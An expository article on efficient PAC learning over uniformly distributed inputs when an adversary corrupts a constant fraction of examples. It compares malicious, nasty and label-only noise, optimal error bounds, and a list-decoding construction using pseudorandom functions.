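# Efficient learning from uniformly distributed examples when an adversary corrupts a constant fraction of them

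## What may the adversary change, and what must the learner achieve?

Computational learning theory studies what algorithms can learn from examples, and how many examples and how much time they need. Its standard model assumes that every example is correct. In robust learning, an adversary has corrupted some of the examples, and the learner must find a rule that predicts well on clean data without knowing which examples were corrupted. Here the adversary corrupts a constant fraction of the examples, say one in twenty, and the clean inputs are uniformly distributed, meaning that every possible input is equally likely. Researchers want to know how accurate any learner can be at a given rate of corruption, and how close an algorithm can get to that accuracy in a reasonable running time.

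### Learning from clean examples

Leslie Valiant introduced the standard model, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. In the version used here, an input x is a string of d bits, each −1 or +1, so there are 2^d possible inputs. A function c, called the target, labels every input −1 or +1. The learner does not know c, but it knows a set of functions that contains c, called the concept class. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) uses conjunctions as its introductory example. A conjunction lists conditions on some of the bits ("bit 3 is +1 and bit 8 is −1") and labels an input +1 exactly when all of them hold. For each bit, a conjunction can require +1, require −1 or ignore the bit, so the class has 3^d members.

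The learner receives n labelled examples (x, c(x)), whose inputs are independent draws from a distribution D, and outputs a hypothesis h. The error of h is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a fresh, clean input:

error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from D.

For every target in the class, a PAC learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a hypothesis with error at most ε. The ε allows for rare inputs missing from the sample, and the δ allows for the chance that the sample is badly unrepresentative.

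For a finite class of |C| concepts, the learner can output any hypothesis from the class that agrees with all n clean examples, provided that n is at least (1/ε)(ln |C| + ln(1/δ)). For conjunctions on 40 bits, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 971 examples. The learner must still find such a hypothesis, and trying all 3^40 conjunctions, about 1.2 × 10^19, would take far too long. Learning theorists therefore call a learner efficient only if both its running time and the number of examples it uses grow at most polynomially in d.

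Conjunctions do have an efficient learner, which Servedio calls the elimination algorithm. It starts with every possible condition on every bit, then deletes each condition violated by an example labelled +1. Suppose d = 40, the learner has 1,000 uniformly distributed examples, and the target is +1 exactly when the first five bits are all +1. This happens with probability 1/32, so about 31 of the examples are labelled +1. Those are almost certainly enough to delete every superfluous condition, leaving exactly the target.

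Now suppose an adversary plants one false example among a thousand, an input whose first five bits are all −1, with the label +1. The algorithm also deletes the five true conditions, leaving a conjunction with no conditions, which labels everything +1. Its error rises from zero to 31/32, about 97%.

### What the uniform distribution gives the learner

In Valiant's original model, which is distribution-independent, the learner must succeed for every distribution D without knowing D. In fixed-distribution learning, D is known in advance and the learner may specialise to it. The uniform distribution on {−1, +1}^d is the most studied case, and it makes many classes easier to learn even without noise. A conjunction that fixes t coordinates holds on a uniform input with probability only 2^(−t), so a learner can ignore long conjunctions with almost no loss of accuracy. This is one reason DNF formulas,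 which label an input +1 when at least one of several conjunctions holds, have much faster known learners under the uniform distribution than under arbitrary ones.

When an adversary is present, the uniform distribution helps in two further ways. It has no heavy points, that is, no single input that carries a non-negligible share of the probability. If one input made up a tenth of the distribution, it would appear about 100 times in 1,000 examples, and an adversary with 50 corruptions could relabel half of the copies and leave the learner guessing about a tenth of all future inputs. On 40 uniform bits each input has probability 2^(−40), and the chance that 1,000 clean examples contain any input twice is less than one in two million. (The learner pays a price for this, since it can never settle the label of an input by collecting many copies and taking a vote.)

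The learner also knows what clean inputs look like. About one uniform input in 1,024 begins with ten bits equal to +1. If 50 inputs in a sample of 1,000 begin this way, the adversary must have planted nearly all of them. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) makes this kind of test quantitative. If the tests come from a sufficiently simple family, the fraction of the sample that passes a test minus the probability that a clean input passes it is roughly a lower bound on the fraction of examples the adversary changed. *Learning Constant-Depth Circuits in Malicious Noise Models* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) uses polynomials as tests and deletes the inputs on which they take implausibly large values. Neither method can identify every corrupted example, because a planted input that looks typical passes all the tests and its false label stays in the data.

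### Four adversaries and one data set

Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, was the first to allow errors in the model. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, then studied systematically how much error learners can withstand. They had faulty teachers and unreliable transmission lines in mind, but they assumed the worst case, an adversary with unlimited computing power who knows the target, the distribution and the internal state of the learning algorithm. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999; journal version 2002), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, gave the adversary still more freedom. These models now also serve as idealised descriptions of data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data. In an interview for Columbia University's *Voices of CS*, Yizhi Huang compares malicious noise to collecting data from many sources,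 some of them hostile, and nasty noise to relying on one source that selectively withholds or alters its data.

The differences between the models are easiest to see on one data set. This comparison uses the 1,000 examples from before, with 40 bits each, five relevant conditions and about 31 positive examples, and a noise rate η of 0.05.

Under malicious noise, examples are generated one at a time. Each starts out clean, but independently with probability η, the adversary can replace both its input and its label with any pair it likes. The adversary knows the earlier examples but not the later ones. With η = 0.05, it gets to replace about 50 of 1,000 examples, give or take seven, and these typically include only one or two of the positive examples. The other 30 or so positive examples reach the learner intact, but the adversary can add misleading examples alongside them. For instance, after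 a positive example appears, it can use its next turn to repeat the same input with the label −1. The learner can't tell from this contradictory pair which label is correct, but the repetition suggests corruption, because clean uniform data would almost never contain the same input twice.

Under strong malicious noise, unlike the standard version, the adversary sees the whole clean data set and the results of all 1,000 coin flips before it writes its first replacement. In the example, it can therefore contradict every surviving positive example and have about 20 replacements left over. It still cannot change an example whose coin landed tails. Kearns and Li suspected that this foresight would matter little, and Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that the standard and strong versions are essentially equivalent.

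Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the complete clean data set, chooses which examples to corrupt, and replaces them with whatever it likes. The only restriction is that the number of corrupted examples must follow the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability η. Klivans and colleagues instead fix the number at ηn rounded down, here exactly 50, and call the model contamination. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) calls it "bounded contamination".

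The nasty adversary may corrupt any 50 examples, so it can change the labels of all 31 positive examples to −1. The learner then holds 1,000 examples, all labeled −1, with no contradictory pairs and with inputs that are still uniformly random. Any other choice of five conditions would have produced the same kind of data, so no amount of computing can reveal which bits matter. The damage is small here because a hypothesis that always answers −1 is wrong on only 3% of inputs. It can be far greater in a class where a few examples reveal the labels of all the others.

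Two differences between malicious and nasty noise account for this. First, malicious noise corrupts examples chosen by coin flips, whereas a nasty adversary chooses which examples to corrupt. Second, only the nasty adversary can selectively remove clean examples. A malicious adversary overwrites only randomly chosen ones, so the 950 or so that remain are still a fair sample of the target. Blanc and colleagues therefore describe malicious noise as additive, meaning that the learner's data amount to a smaller clean sample with some bad examples added. Under nasty noise, even the untouched examples may misrepresent the target, because the adversary can remove the informative ones.

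Under label-only noise, the nasty adversary still sees the whole data set and picks about ηn examples, but it may only flip their labels. Bshouty and colleagues also introduced this variant, which they called nasty classification noise. The attack on the 31 positive examples is still possible because it changed only labels. But the adversary can no longer add inputs of its own, so it can't create contradictory pairs or fill the sample with unusual strings.

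Agnostic noise is closely related, but the adversary must commit before the sample is drawn. It chooses a possibly randomised labelling function f that disagrees with the target on at most an η fraction of inputs, and the learner receives independent examples labelled by f. In the running example, f could always answer −1, which disagrees with the target on 1/32 of inputs, or 3.1%, within the 5% limit. Committing in advance weakens the adversary little because, as Blanc notes, any learner that handles agnostic noise can be turned into one that handles label-only noise with a polynomial increase in examples and running time. Much of the literature on agnostic learning measures error against f, so a hypothesis that always answers −1 would have zero error here. The following sections measure error against the true target, which gives that hypothesis an error of 3.1%.

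### Why random label noise is easier

Random label noise, which involves no adversary, behaves very differently. Each label flips independently with the same probability η, whatever the input. In the example, about 48 negative examples would become positive and one or two positives would become negative, so well over half of the +1 labels would be false. The true conditions would still be detectable from averages. Among the examples labelled +1, the first bit would equal +1 about 68% of the time, while an irrelevant bit would do so about half the time.

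The underlying reason is a short calculation. Suppose that a hypothesis has error e. It disagrees with a noisy example if it is wrong and the label is intact, or if it is right and the label has flipped, which gives a disagreement rate of

e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e.

For η below 1/2, a hypothesis with smaller true error e also has a smaller expected disagreement with the noisy data. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes this as preserving the order of the hypotheses. This property justifies the most common principle in learning theory, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is to choose the concept that disagrees with the fewest examples in the data set.

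Efficient algorithms can often exploit the same regularity without performing ERM. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, considered learners that receive estimates of averages over the distribution instead of individual examples. Random flips shrink the average of g(x)·y by exactly the factor 1 − 2η for any function g of the input, and the learner can correct for that. Every class with an efficient learner of this type is efficiently learnable under random label noise at any rate below 1/2, although the running time grows as the rate approaches 1/2. Servedio reports that most standard PAC algorithms can be written in this form. The well-known exception is the class of parity functions, which multiply together a fixed subset of the bits. Solving linear equations finds a parity quickly from clean data, but no polynomial-time method is known when the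 labels have random noise.

An adversary does not have to preserve any order. In the nasty attack above, the true target disagrees with 31 examples, while the wrong answer, "always −1", disagrees with none.

### What it means to tolerate a constant rate

Even so, Blanc and colleagues recall that ERM, which picks the concept that agrees with the most examples, reaches an error of at most a constant times η for every PAC-learnable class, under both malicious and nasty noise. The adversary can distort the comparison between two concepts only through the examples it controls, so a concept far from the target still agrees with fewer examples than the target does. If running time did not matter, the two models would differ only in the constant.

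The obstacle is carrying out the search, though this is easy for some classes. A symmetric function depends only on how many bits are +1, so ERM reduces to a majority vote among the examples with each count. But Diochnos presents ERM as computationally hard even for conjunctions without negated bits. To separate this difficulty from the rest of the problem, theorists often grant the learner an ERM oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that takes a data set and returns a concept that agrees with the most examples. An algorithm that is efficient with such an oracle is also efficient without it for any class where the oracle can be implemented in polynomial time.

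A learner tolerates a constant noise rate if its error is at most an arbitrarily small ε plus a term that depends on η and does not grow with d. A bound of d·η would be worthless, because at η = 0.05 it exceeds 1 once the inputs have more than 20 bits. The requirement also excludes methods that work only when corruption is rare. An algorithm that needs m clean examples will usually succeed if η is far below 1/m, because the adversary is unlikely to corrupt any of them. Kearns and Li raised the tolerable malicious rate to roughly (log m)/m with a general method that runs the algorithm many times on different samples, tests the resulting hypotheses on fresh data and keeps the best. For conjunctions on 40 bits, with m = 971, this rate is still below 1%, and it shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer because m grows with d.

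The algorithm of Klivans and colleagues for learning constant-depth circuits (networks of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers) does meet the definition of tolerating a constant rate of noise. Under nasty noise at rate η, for any η, it reaches error 2η + ε. At η = 0.05 that means 10% plus ε, whether the inputs have 40 bits or 40,000. However, when the circuits have polynomial size, its running time grows faster than any polynomial in d, so it is not efficient in the sense defined above.

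## What is the lowest error any learner can reach at a given noise rate?

Even a learner with unlimited running time and examples can't always reach zero error, because the adversary can make two different targets produce the same data. The unavoidable error depends on how large the distance between two such targets can be, where distance is the probability that they disagree on a clean input.

### Two targets behind one data set

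Let f₀ and f₁ be two concepts at distance s, and suppose that f₀ is the target. Under malicious noise, a fraction 1 − η of the examples reach the learner clean, and a fraction s of those fall in the region where f₀ and f₁ disagree. The adversary uses each of its turns to draw an input from the same region and give it f₁'s label. The planted examples exactly balance the clean ones when

η = (1 − η)s, or s = η/(1 − η).

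Every input in the region then appears equally often with each label. If f₁ had been the target, the adversary could have produced exactly the same distribution of data by planting f₀'s labels, so drawing more examples doesn't help. At η = 0.05 the critical distance is 5.3%. Out of 1,000 examples, about 950 are clean, and about 50 of those lie in the region. The adversary plants the other 50 examples there with the opposite labels.

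If the two concepts are closer together than this, the adversary needs only some of its turns and can give correct examples on the rest. Kearns and Li proved this limit by the method of induced distributions. They stated it as a bound on the noise rate, which must be below ε/(1 + ε) for any learner to guarantee error ε. A learner that has to be right 90% of the time can therefore tolerate a malicious noise rate of at most about 9%.

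A nasty adversary can hide a larger difference, because each change removes a piece of evidence for the true target and adds one for the false target. Suppose f₀ and f₁ are at distance 2η. The adversary flips the label of each example in the region where they disagree with probability 1/2. Each example then changes with probability 2η × 1/2 = η, independently of the others, which is exactly the rate the model allows. The labels in the region become fair coin tosses whichever concept is the target. At η = 0.05, the region holds about 100 of the 1,000 examples, and the adversary flips about 50. This attack changes only labels and follows a rule the adversary could have fixed in advance, so it also works under label-only and agnostic noise.

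Any prediction on an input in the region is wrong for exactly one of the two targets. A hypothesis's errors against f₀ and f₁ therefore add up to at least s, so at least one of them is s/2 or more. No learner can guarantee an error below η/(2(1 − η)) under malicious noise, or below η under nasty or label-only noise.

### Heavy points and hypotheses that toss coins

The bound doubles if the hypothesis is deterministic and the whole region is a single heavy point. The hypothesis must label that point +1 or −1, and either label gives error s against one of the two targets. Bshouty and colleagues used this construction to show that no deterministic hypothesis can guarantee an error below 2η under nasty noise.

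A randomised hypothesis can avoid the doubling by labelling the heavy point +1 with probability 1/2, tossing a fresh coin for each prediction. Its error, averaged over the tosses, is then s/2 against either target. Tossing one coin during training and outputting the resulting deterministic hypothesis would not be enough, because that hypothesis would have error s half the time and a PAC learner must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. Blanc argues that randomised hypotheses are the natural standard here because the adversary already generates its labels at random. He compares them to weather forecasts, where a probability of rain is more useful than a yes or no.

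When the region consists of many light points, a deterministic hypothesis can also have an error of s/2 against each of f₀ and f₁ by following f₀ on half of the region and f₁ on the other half.

### Why maximising agreement reaches the deterministic limits

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) matches both deterministic bounds, and the proofs only require counting. Suppose the adversary has corrupted ηn of n examples. (The exact fraction varies between samples, but the variation vanishes as n grows.) The target can disagree only with corrupted examples, so it disagrees with at most ηn. ERM returns a concept that disagrees with no more examples than the target does, so at most ηn as well.

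In the worst case under malicious noise, all these disagreements fall on the (1 − η)n clean examples, and the returned concept is wrong on a fraction η/(1 − η) of them. Since the clean examples are a fair sample, its true error is at most η/(1 − η) + ε once the sample is large enough.

Under nasty noise, the untouched examples are no longer a fair sample, so the proof uses the original clean data set instead. The returned concept disagrees with at most ηn of the examples the learner received, and at most ηn of those examples differ from the original data. The concept therefore disagrees with at most 2ηn of the original examples, and its true error is at most 2η + ε.

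The number of examples needed depends on the size of the class. For a finite class C, by a standard bound on sample averages, ln(|C|/δ)/(2ε²) fair examples are enough to ensure, with probability 1 − δ, that no concept's true error exceeds its observed error by more than ε. For conjunctions on 40 bits, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is about 9,700 examples, ten times the 971 needed without noise.

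The counting works because ERM uses examples with both labels. The elimination algorithm for conjunctions uses only positive examples, and Kearns and Li show that this severely limits the noise a learner can tolerate, even with unlimited computing time. If the inputs may have any distribution, no learner that uses only positive examples of conjunctions on d bits can guarantee error ε with high confidence at a malicious noise rate of ε/(d − 1) or more. For d = 40 and ε = 0.05, that rate is 0.13%. Their proof uses d conjunctions and d inputs, where each conjunction rejects a different input. The adversary takes the input that the target rejects, labels it positive, and inserts it so that it appears as often as each of the others. The learner then cannot tell which of the d positive examples is false.

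### The optimal errors

ERM matches the lower bound for deterministic hypotheses, but learners that match the lower bounds for randomised ones took much longer to find. For malicious noise, Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues proved in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (1999) that no randomised hypothesis can achieve an error below η/(2(1 − η)), half the deterministic limit. They also showed how to approach this bound with a sample larger than the set of all possible inputs, which means the learner can largely memorise the labels. For 40-bit inputs, this would require more than a trillion examples.

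They also looked for a learner whose sample size is proportional to the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the concepts in the class can label in every possible way. With that many examples, they could only reduce the error to 6/7 of the deterministic limit. At η = 0.05, that is an error of 4.5%, compared with a lower bound of 2.6%. No one knew whether a learner could close this gap without an enormous sample until 2026, when Blanc constructed one that needs on the order of VC dimension/ε² examples.

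Bshouty and colleagues had shown only that the optimal error of randomised hypotheses under nasty noise lies between η and 2η. Blanc showed that a learner can reach η if it knows the distribution of the inputs, but that the best achievable error is 3η/2 if it must work for every distribution. He also showed that under label-only noise a learner can reach η whether or not it knows the distribution.

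The table gives the optimal errors, leaving out the arbitrarily small ε. The last column gives the noise rate at which each error reaches 50%, the same as guessing at random.

| Noise | Hypothesis | Optimal error | η = 0.05 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.2 | η = 0.3 | Reaches 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Deterministic | η/(1 − η) | 5.3% | 11.1% | 25% | 42.9% | η = 1/3 |
| Malicious | Randomised | η/(2(1 − η)) | 2.6% | 5.6% | 12.5% | 21.4% | η = 1/2 |
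| Nasty | Deterministic | 2η | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | η = 1/4 |
| Nasty | Randomised, distribution unknown | 3η/2 | 7.5% | 15% | 30% | 45% | η = 1/3 |
| Nasty | Randomised, distribution known | η | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | η = 1/2 |
| Label-only | Deterministic | 2η | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | η = 1/4 |
| Label-only | Randomised | η | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | η = 1/2 |

The 60% entries are worse than coin tossing. They arise when one input has 60% of the probability and the adversary has flipped half of that input's labels, so a deterministic hypothesis that mislabels that input is wrong 60% of the time.

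ERM is optimal among deterministic hypotheses for all three kinds of noise, so it can be used without knowing which kind is present. Blanc proves that no single randomised learner can do the same. Suppose that two concepts disagree only on an input x, and that x makes up 30% of the data, with two thirds of its copies labelled +1 and one third labelled −1. This could be malicious noise at rate 0.1, where the true label is +1 and the adversary added every copy labelled −1. Then x makes up 20/90 = 22% of clean inputs, and to stay within the error limit of 5.6%, the hypothesis must output +1 on x with probability at least 3/4. It could also be label-only noise at rate 0.2, where the true label is −1 and the adversary flipped two thirds of the copies. Then x makes up 30% of clean inputs, and to stay within the error limit of 20%, the hypothesis must output +1 on x with probability at most 2/3.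 No probability satisfies both conditions, but a learner given the true frequency of x could tell the two cases apart.

### Where the extra η/2 comes from

The value 3η/2 for nasty noise lies strictly between the bounds that were known before. The upper half of the proof is short. On the examples that the adversary left alone, Blanc's malicious-noise learner has an error of at most η/(2(1 − η)), and these make up a fraction 1 − η of the original clean sample. In the worst case, it is wrong on every original example that the adversary replaced, which adds η. The total is

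(1 − η) · η/(2(1 − η)) + η = η/2 + η = 3η/2.

Blanc gives a construction in which the hypothesis is unavoidably wrong on everything the adversary removed, so assuming this is not too pessimistic. The construction needs a class that can label some set of inputs in every possible way, and it works best when the set is large. The following example uses 100 inputs, η = 0.05 and a data set of 1,000 examples.

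In the clean data, input A appears about 41 times, input B about 50 times, and each of the other 98 inputs about nine times. The adversary uses its 50 corruptions on the copies of B. It flips the labels of nine of them and replaces the other 41 with wrongly labeled copies of A. The learner now sees A about 82 times, with the labels evenly split. It also sees each of the 99 other inputs about nine times, always with the same label for a given input. One of those 99 labels is false, but the learner cannot tell which one from the data.

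On A, the learner can do no better than toss a coin, which costs it half of 4.1%. On the other 99 inputs, it does best to trust the labels, since 98 of them are correct. This makes it wrong on B, which accounts for 5% of clean inputs, so its total error is about 7%. As the number of inputs in the construction grows, A's share of the clean distribution rises towards 5% and the total approaches 7.5%, or 3η/2. (Trusting the labels stops being worthwhile at η = 1/3, where the single false label costs as much as all the correct ones gain. At that point 3η/2 equals 1/2.)

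This attack depends on the learner not knowing how common B is. A learner that knew the distribution would expect about 50 copies of B, find only nine, and could identify the suspect label. Blanc shows that a trustworthy sample of unlabelled inputs can take the place of a full description of the distribution, with a size on the order of VC dimension/ε⁴ up to logarithmic factors. A malicious adversary could not carry out the attack, because the examples it overwrites are chosen at random and about 95% of the copies of B would survive.

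Blanc and colleagues had earlier shown how to convert any learner that reaches error τ under malicious noise on every distribution into one with error of about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. They asked whether the added η could be smaller for randomised hypotheses. It can't be cut to η/2, because that would turn the optimal malicious-noise learner into a nasty-noise learner with error η, which the construction with A and B rules out.

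### What changes when the inputs are uniform

The learner knows that the inputs are uniformly distributed, so the 3η/2 row of the table does not apply. Because no single input has a large probability, deterministic hypotheses can do almost exactly as well as randomised ones.

A learner can make a randomised hypothesis deterministic by tossing the hypothesis's coin once for each input and fixing the resulting label. The error of the deterministic hypothesis is the total probability of the inputs whose fixed labels are wrong. Its expected value is the error of the randomised hypothesis, and because the tosses are independent, its variance is at most p/4, where p is the probability of the most likely input. For uniformly distributed 40-bit inputs, p is 2^(−40), so the standard deviation is at most 2^(−21), or about one in two million. But if one input had probability 0.1, a single toss could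 change the error by ten percentage points.

Blanc proves more generally that, except with probability δ, freezing increases the error by at most a constant times √(p · ln(1/δ)). His method computes each coin toss when needed from a short random seed, so it doesn't have to store a trillion of them. The tosses generated this way are independent enough for the proof to hold.

Under the uniform distribution, the lowest achievable error is η/(2(1 − η)) for malicious noise and η for nasty or label-only noise, with either kind of hypothesis. At η = 0.05, these are 2.6% and 5%. The constant-depth circuit learner of Klivans and colleagues guarantees error 2η + ε under nasty noise, which is within a factor of two of the optimum, apart from the ε.

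ERM does not reach the better values, even on uniform inputs. It always returns a concept from the class, so when the adversary makes f₀ and f₁ indistinguishable, it may return the wrong one and have an error of 2η. Blanc proves that choosing at random among concepts in the class doesn't solve the problem either, using a class in which each concept is positive on exactly one input. The same idea works for uniform bits. Consider the 16 conjunctions that specify all of the first four bits. Each is positive on 1/16 of inputs, and a label-only adversary with η = 1/16 can change nearly all the positive labels to −1. The learner then has no information about which of the 16 is the target. Always answering −1 gives an error of 6.25%. Picking one of the 16 at random gives an average error of 11.7%, because any wrong pick errs on 12.5% of inputs. An optimal learner must therefore be able to output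 hypotheses from outside the class.

### When the lower bounds do not apply

All these lower bounds require the class to contain suitable concepts. This is a weak requirement if the adversary can also choose the distribution. Kearns and Li need only two concepts and four inputs, one for each way the two concepts can label an input, because they can give each input whatever probability the proof requires. The uniform distribution, however, fixes the distance between every pair of concepts. If no two concepts are at the critical distance, the argument gives a lower bound on the error of only half the largest distance below the critical one.

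For conjunctions this makes little difference. At η = 0.05 the critical distance under nasty noise is 10%. Suppose one conjunction requires bits 1, 2, 3 and 4 to be +1, and another requires bits 1, 2, 5 and 6 to be +1. They disagree on 6/64 of inputs, or 9.4%, so every learner must have an error of at least 4.7% on one of them, nearly the full 5%.

Parity functions are the opposite extreme, because any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs. The adversary therefore can't disguise one as another until the critical distance reaches 1/2, which happens at η = 1/4 under nasty noise. Below that rate, the target disagrees with at most a fraction η of a large data set, while every other parity disagrees with at least about 1/2 − η, which is more. ERM therefore identifies the target and has zero error. The same reasoning works under malicious noise up to η = 1/3, since each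 wrong parity disagrees with half of the clean examples. Running time is the only obstacle to learning parities at these noise rates.

### Corrupting only labels, at random points

An adversary can keep the error above zero if it can either write new inputs or choose which examples to corrupt. If it can do neither, so that coin tosses select the examples and it can only flip their labels, the lower bound disappears for every noise rate below 1/2.

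The calculation for random label noise carries over, even though the adversary may now leave some of its examples unflipped. Among the examples on which a concept and the target differ, it can flip at most about a fraction η of the labels. A concept at distance e therefore disagrees with at least about (1 − 2η)e more of the data than the target does, and given enough examples, ERM will not choose it, however small e is. At η = 0.3, ERM's error can thus be brought arbitrarily close to zero, whereas a nasty adversary can force an error of 30% even on a learner that knows the distribution.

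Under Massart noise, each input has its own probability of a flipped label, and none of these probabilities exceeds η. The random label noise that Kearns studied is the special case in which they are all equal. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for learning linear threshold functions under Tsybakov noise, a harder model in which the flipping probability may come arbitrarily close to 1/2 on part of the domain. A linear threshold function labels an input by whether a weighted sum of its coordinates exceeds a threshold. The algorithm's error comes arbitrarily close to the best possible, provided that the input distribution and the noise are both spherically symmetric.

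## How can list-decoding recover a target from corrupted labels?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) comes within a constant factor of the best possible error, but it generally requires searching an exponentially large class. Blanc and colleagues built a class for which a polynomial-time learner can avoid this search. A small part of each concept's labels encodes a description of the concept. The encoding is redundant enough that the learner can narrow the description down to a short list of candidates, even after an adversary corrupts a constant fraction of the examples. The learner then compares the candidates with the data.

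The class is artificial, built to separate malicious noise from nasty noise, and nobody would meet it in an application. (Blanc and colleagues call a related class, made of similar parts, "artificial".) But a single class that is easy under one kind of noise and hard under the other is enough to disprove a general claim that the two are equally difficult. The construction also shows that an efficient learner can withstand a constant rate of malicious noise on a class whose labels look almost entirely random.

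### A secret key written into the labels

Each concept in the class corresponds to a secret d-bit key k, so there are 2^d concepts. Everything except the key is public. The domain has two parts, a small key side and a much larger value side. On the value side, the label of an input x is f_k(x), where f_k is a function that anyone with the key can compute and that looks random to everyone else. The key side stores an encoded copy of k. An error-correcting code turns the d bits of k into a longer string of w bits, and the key side is split into w equal blocks. Every input in block j is labeled with the jth bit of the encoded key.

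A learner that found k could compute every label in the domain. Without noise, finding k would be easy, because one example from each block reveals the whole encoded key.

Each bit needs a whole block because the learner cannot choose its inputs. If a bit were stored on a single 128-bit input, the learner would practically never see it. A block contains exponentially many inputs, and a random sample of polynomial size hits every block many times.

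The key side makes up a fraction 2κ′η of the domain, where η is the malicious noise rate that the learner must tolerate, κ is a constant between 1/2 and 1, and κ′ is halfway between 1/2 and κ. Blanc and colleagues chose this size so that nasty noise at the lower rate κη makes the class intractable. With η = 0.05 and κ = 0.9, κ′ is 0.7 and the key side is 7% of the domain. The examples below use these values and 128-bit keys.

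At this noise rate, the critical distance under malicious noise is 5.3%, so a key side of that size or smaller would be useless. If the key side is 7%, its clean examples outnumber the most the adversary can add by about four to three.

### Why the value side reveals nothing on its own

The functions f_k form a pseudorandom function family. Given the key, anyone can compute f_k(x) in polynomial time. Without it, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell f_k from a truly random function, which labels each input by an independent toss of a fair coin. To make this precise, let an algorithm A ask an unknown function for its values on any inputs it likes, and then output 0 or 1. For a uniformly random key, every polynomial-time A and every constant c, the family must satisfy

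|Pr[A outputs 1 on f_k] − Pr[A outputs 1 on a random function]| < 1/d^c

once d is large enough.

This rules out efficient learning from the value side alone. Suppose a learner could use examples of f_k to predict its labels on fresh inputs with 51% accuracy. Someone could then train the learner on some values of an unknown function and test it on others. For a truly random function, its accuracy on new inputs would average 50%, so a consistent 51% would distinguish f_k from a random function. In the class of Blanc and colleagues, an efficient learner with no other information would therefore do no better than guessing, even if 93% of the examples were clean.

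The value side contains plenty of information about the key, so the obstacle is running time. If the functions for different keys behave like independent random functions, a wrong key matches 150 clean labels with probability 2^(−150). There are 2^128 keys, so the chance that any wrong key matches all 150 is about one in four million. A learner with unlimited time could try every key, but at a billion keys per second this would take about 10^22 years.

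Pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute, but given its output on a random input, no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces this output, except with negligible probability. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed how to turn any one-way function into a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali had already shown how to build a pseudorandom function from such a generator. Their method applies a length-doubling generator to the key and keeps the left or right half of the result, depending on the first bit of the input. It then repeats this step on the half it kept, once for each remaining bit. One bit of the final string can serve as the label.

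One-way functions are conjectured to exist. Their existence would imply P ≠ NP, and most of cryptography relies on it. Blanc and colleagues need the conjecture only to prove that nasty noise makes their class hard to learn. Their learner would work with any functions f_k that are easy to compute.

### Why the key needs a code

If the key side repeated each of the 128 key bits in its own block, without a code, the learner would have far too many candidate keys to test. At η = 0.05, a malicious adversary can make the learner misread about 38% of the blocks, or 48 of the 128, and about 10^36 keys lie within 48 flips of any given string.

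An error-correcting code avoids this by using only strings that are far apart. It maps each message, here the key, to a longer string called a codeword. The Hamming distance between two strings of the same length is the number of positions in which they differ, often expressed as a fraction of the length. If different codewords are far apart, a damaged codeword can be close to only a few of them.

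The parity functions provide a small example. There are eight parities on three bits, counting the empty one, which always equals +1. Writing out the labels of each parity on all eight inputs gives eight codewords of length 8, and any two of them differ in exactly four positions. If an adversary flips one bit of a codeword, the original is still the closest codeword. If it flips two, this may no longer be true. The string

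++++++−−

is two flips away from each of the codewords ++++++++, ++++−−−− and ++−−++−−. A decoder that must return a single codeword can only guess.

Recovering a single codeword in this way is called unique decoding, and in a large binary code it fails once the adversary can flip a quarter of the bits. If a fraction q of the codewords have +1 in some position, two randomly chosen codewords differ there with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1/2. Two codewords therefore differ in at most half of their positions on average, so the closest pair in a large code cannot be much further apart than that. If the adversary flips half of the bits in which that pair differs, about a quarter of the total, the resulting string is equally far from both codewords.

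### Settling for a short list

In the 1950s, Peter Elias proposed letting the decoder return several candidates, provided that the right one is among them. A code is (p, L)-list-decodable if, for every string, at most L codewords can be reached by flipping at most a fraction p of its bits. In *List-Decodability of Linear Codes*, Guruswami (2010) describes this geometrically. Unique decoding requires the balls of radius p around the codewords to be disjoint, whereas list-decoding lets them overlap as long as no string lies in more than L of them.

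The parity code shows why the list can stay short even when the adversary flips almost half of the bits. The correlation between a string and a codeword is the fraction of positions where they agree minus the fraction where they differ. By Parseval's identity, the squares of a string's correlations with all the parities add up to 1. The string ++++++−− has correlation 1/2 with the three codewords above and −1/2 with a fourth. The squares of these four correlations add up to 1, so the string's correlation with each of the other four parities is zero.

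Now suppose an adversary flips at most a fraction 1/2 − τ of the bits. The damaged string's correlation with the original codeword is still at least 2τ, and at most 1/(4τ²) codewords can have a correlation that high. For τ = 0.05, which allows 45% of the bits to be wrong, the list contains at most 100 codewords, however long the code is.

Doron's *Binary Codes with Distance Close to Half* gives a more general version called the Johnson bound. If any two codewords differ in at least a fraction 1/2 − ε of their positions, then only on the order of 1/ε codewords lie within a fraction 1/2 − √ε of any string. To tolerate 45% wrong bits under this bound, the codewords must differ in at least 49.75% of their positions, and the list contains on the order of 400 codewords. List-decoding thus nearly doubles the fraction of wrong bits from which a decoder can recover, from just under a quarter to just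 under half.

### Finding the list in polynomial time

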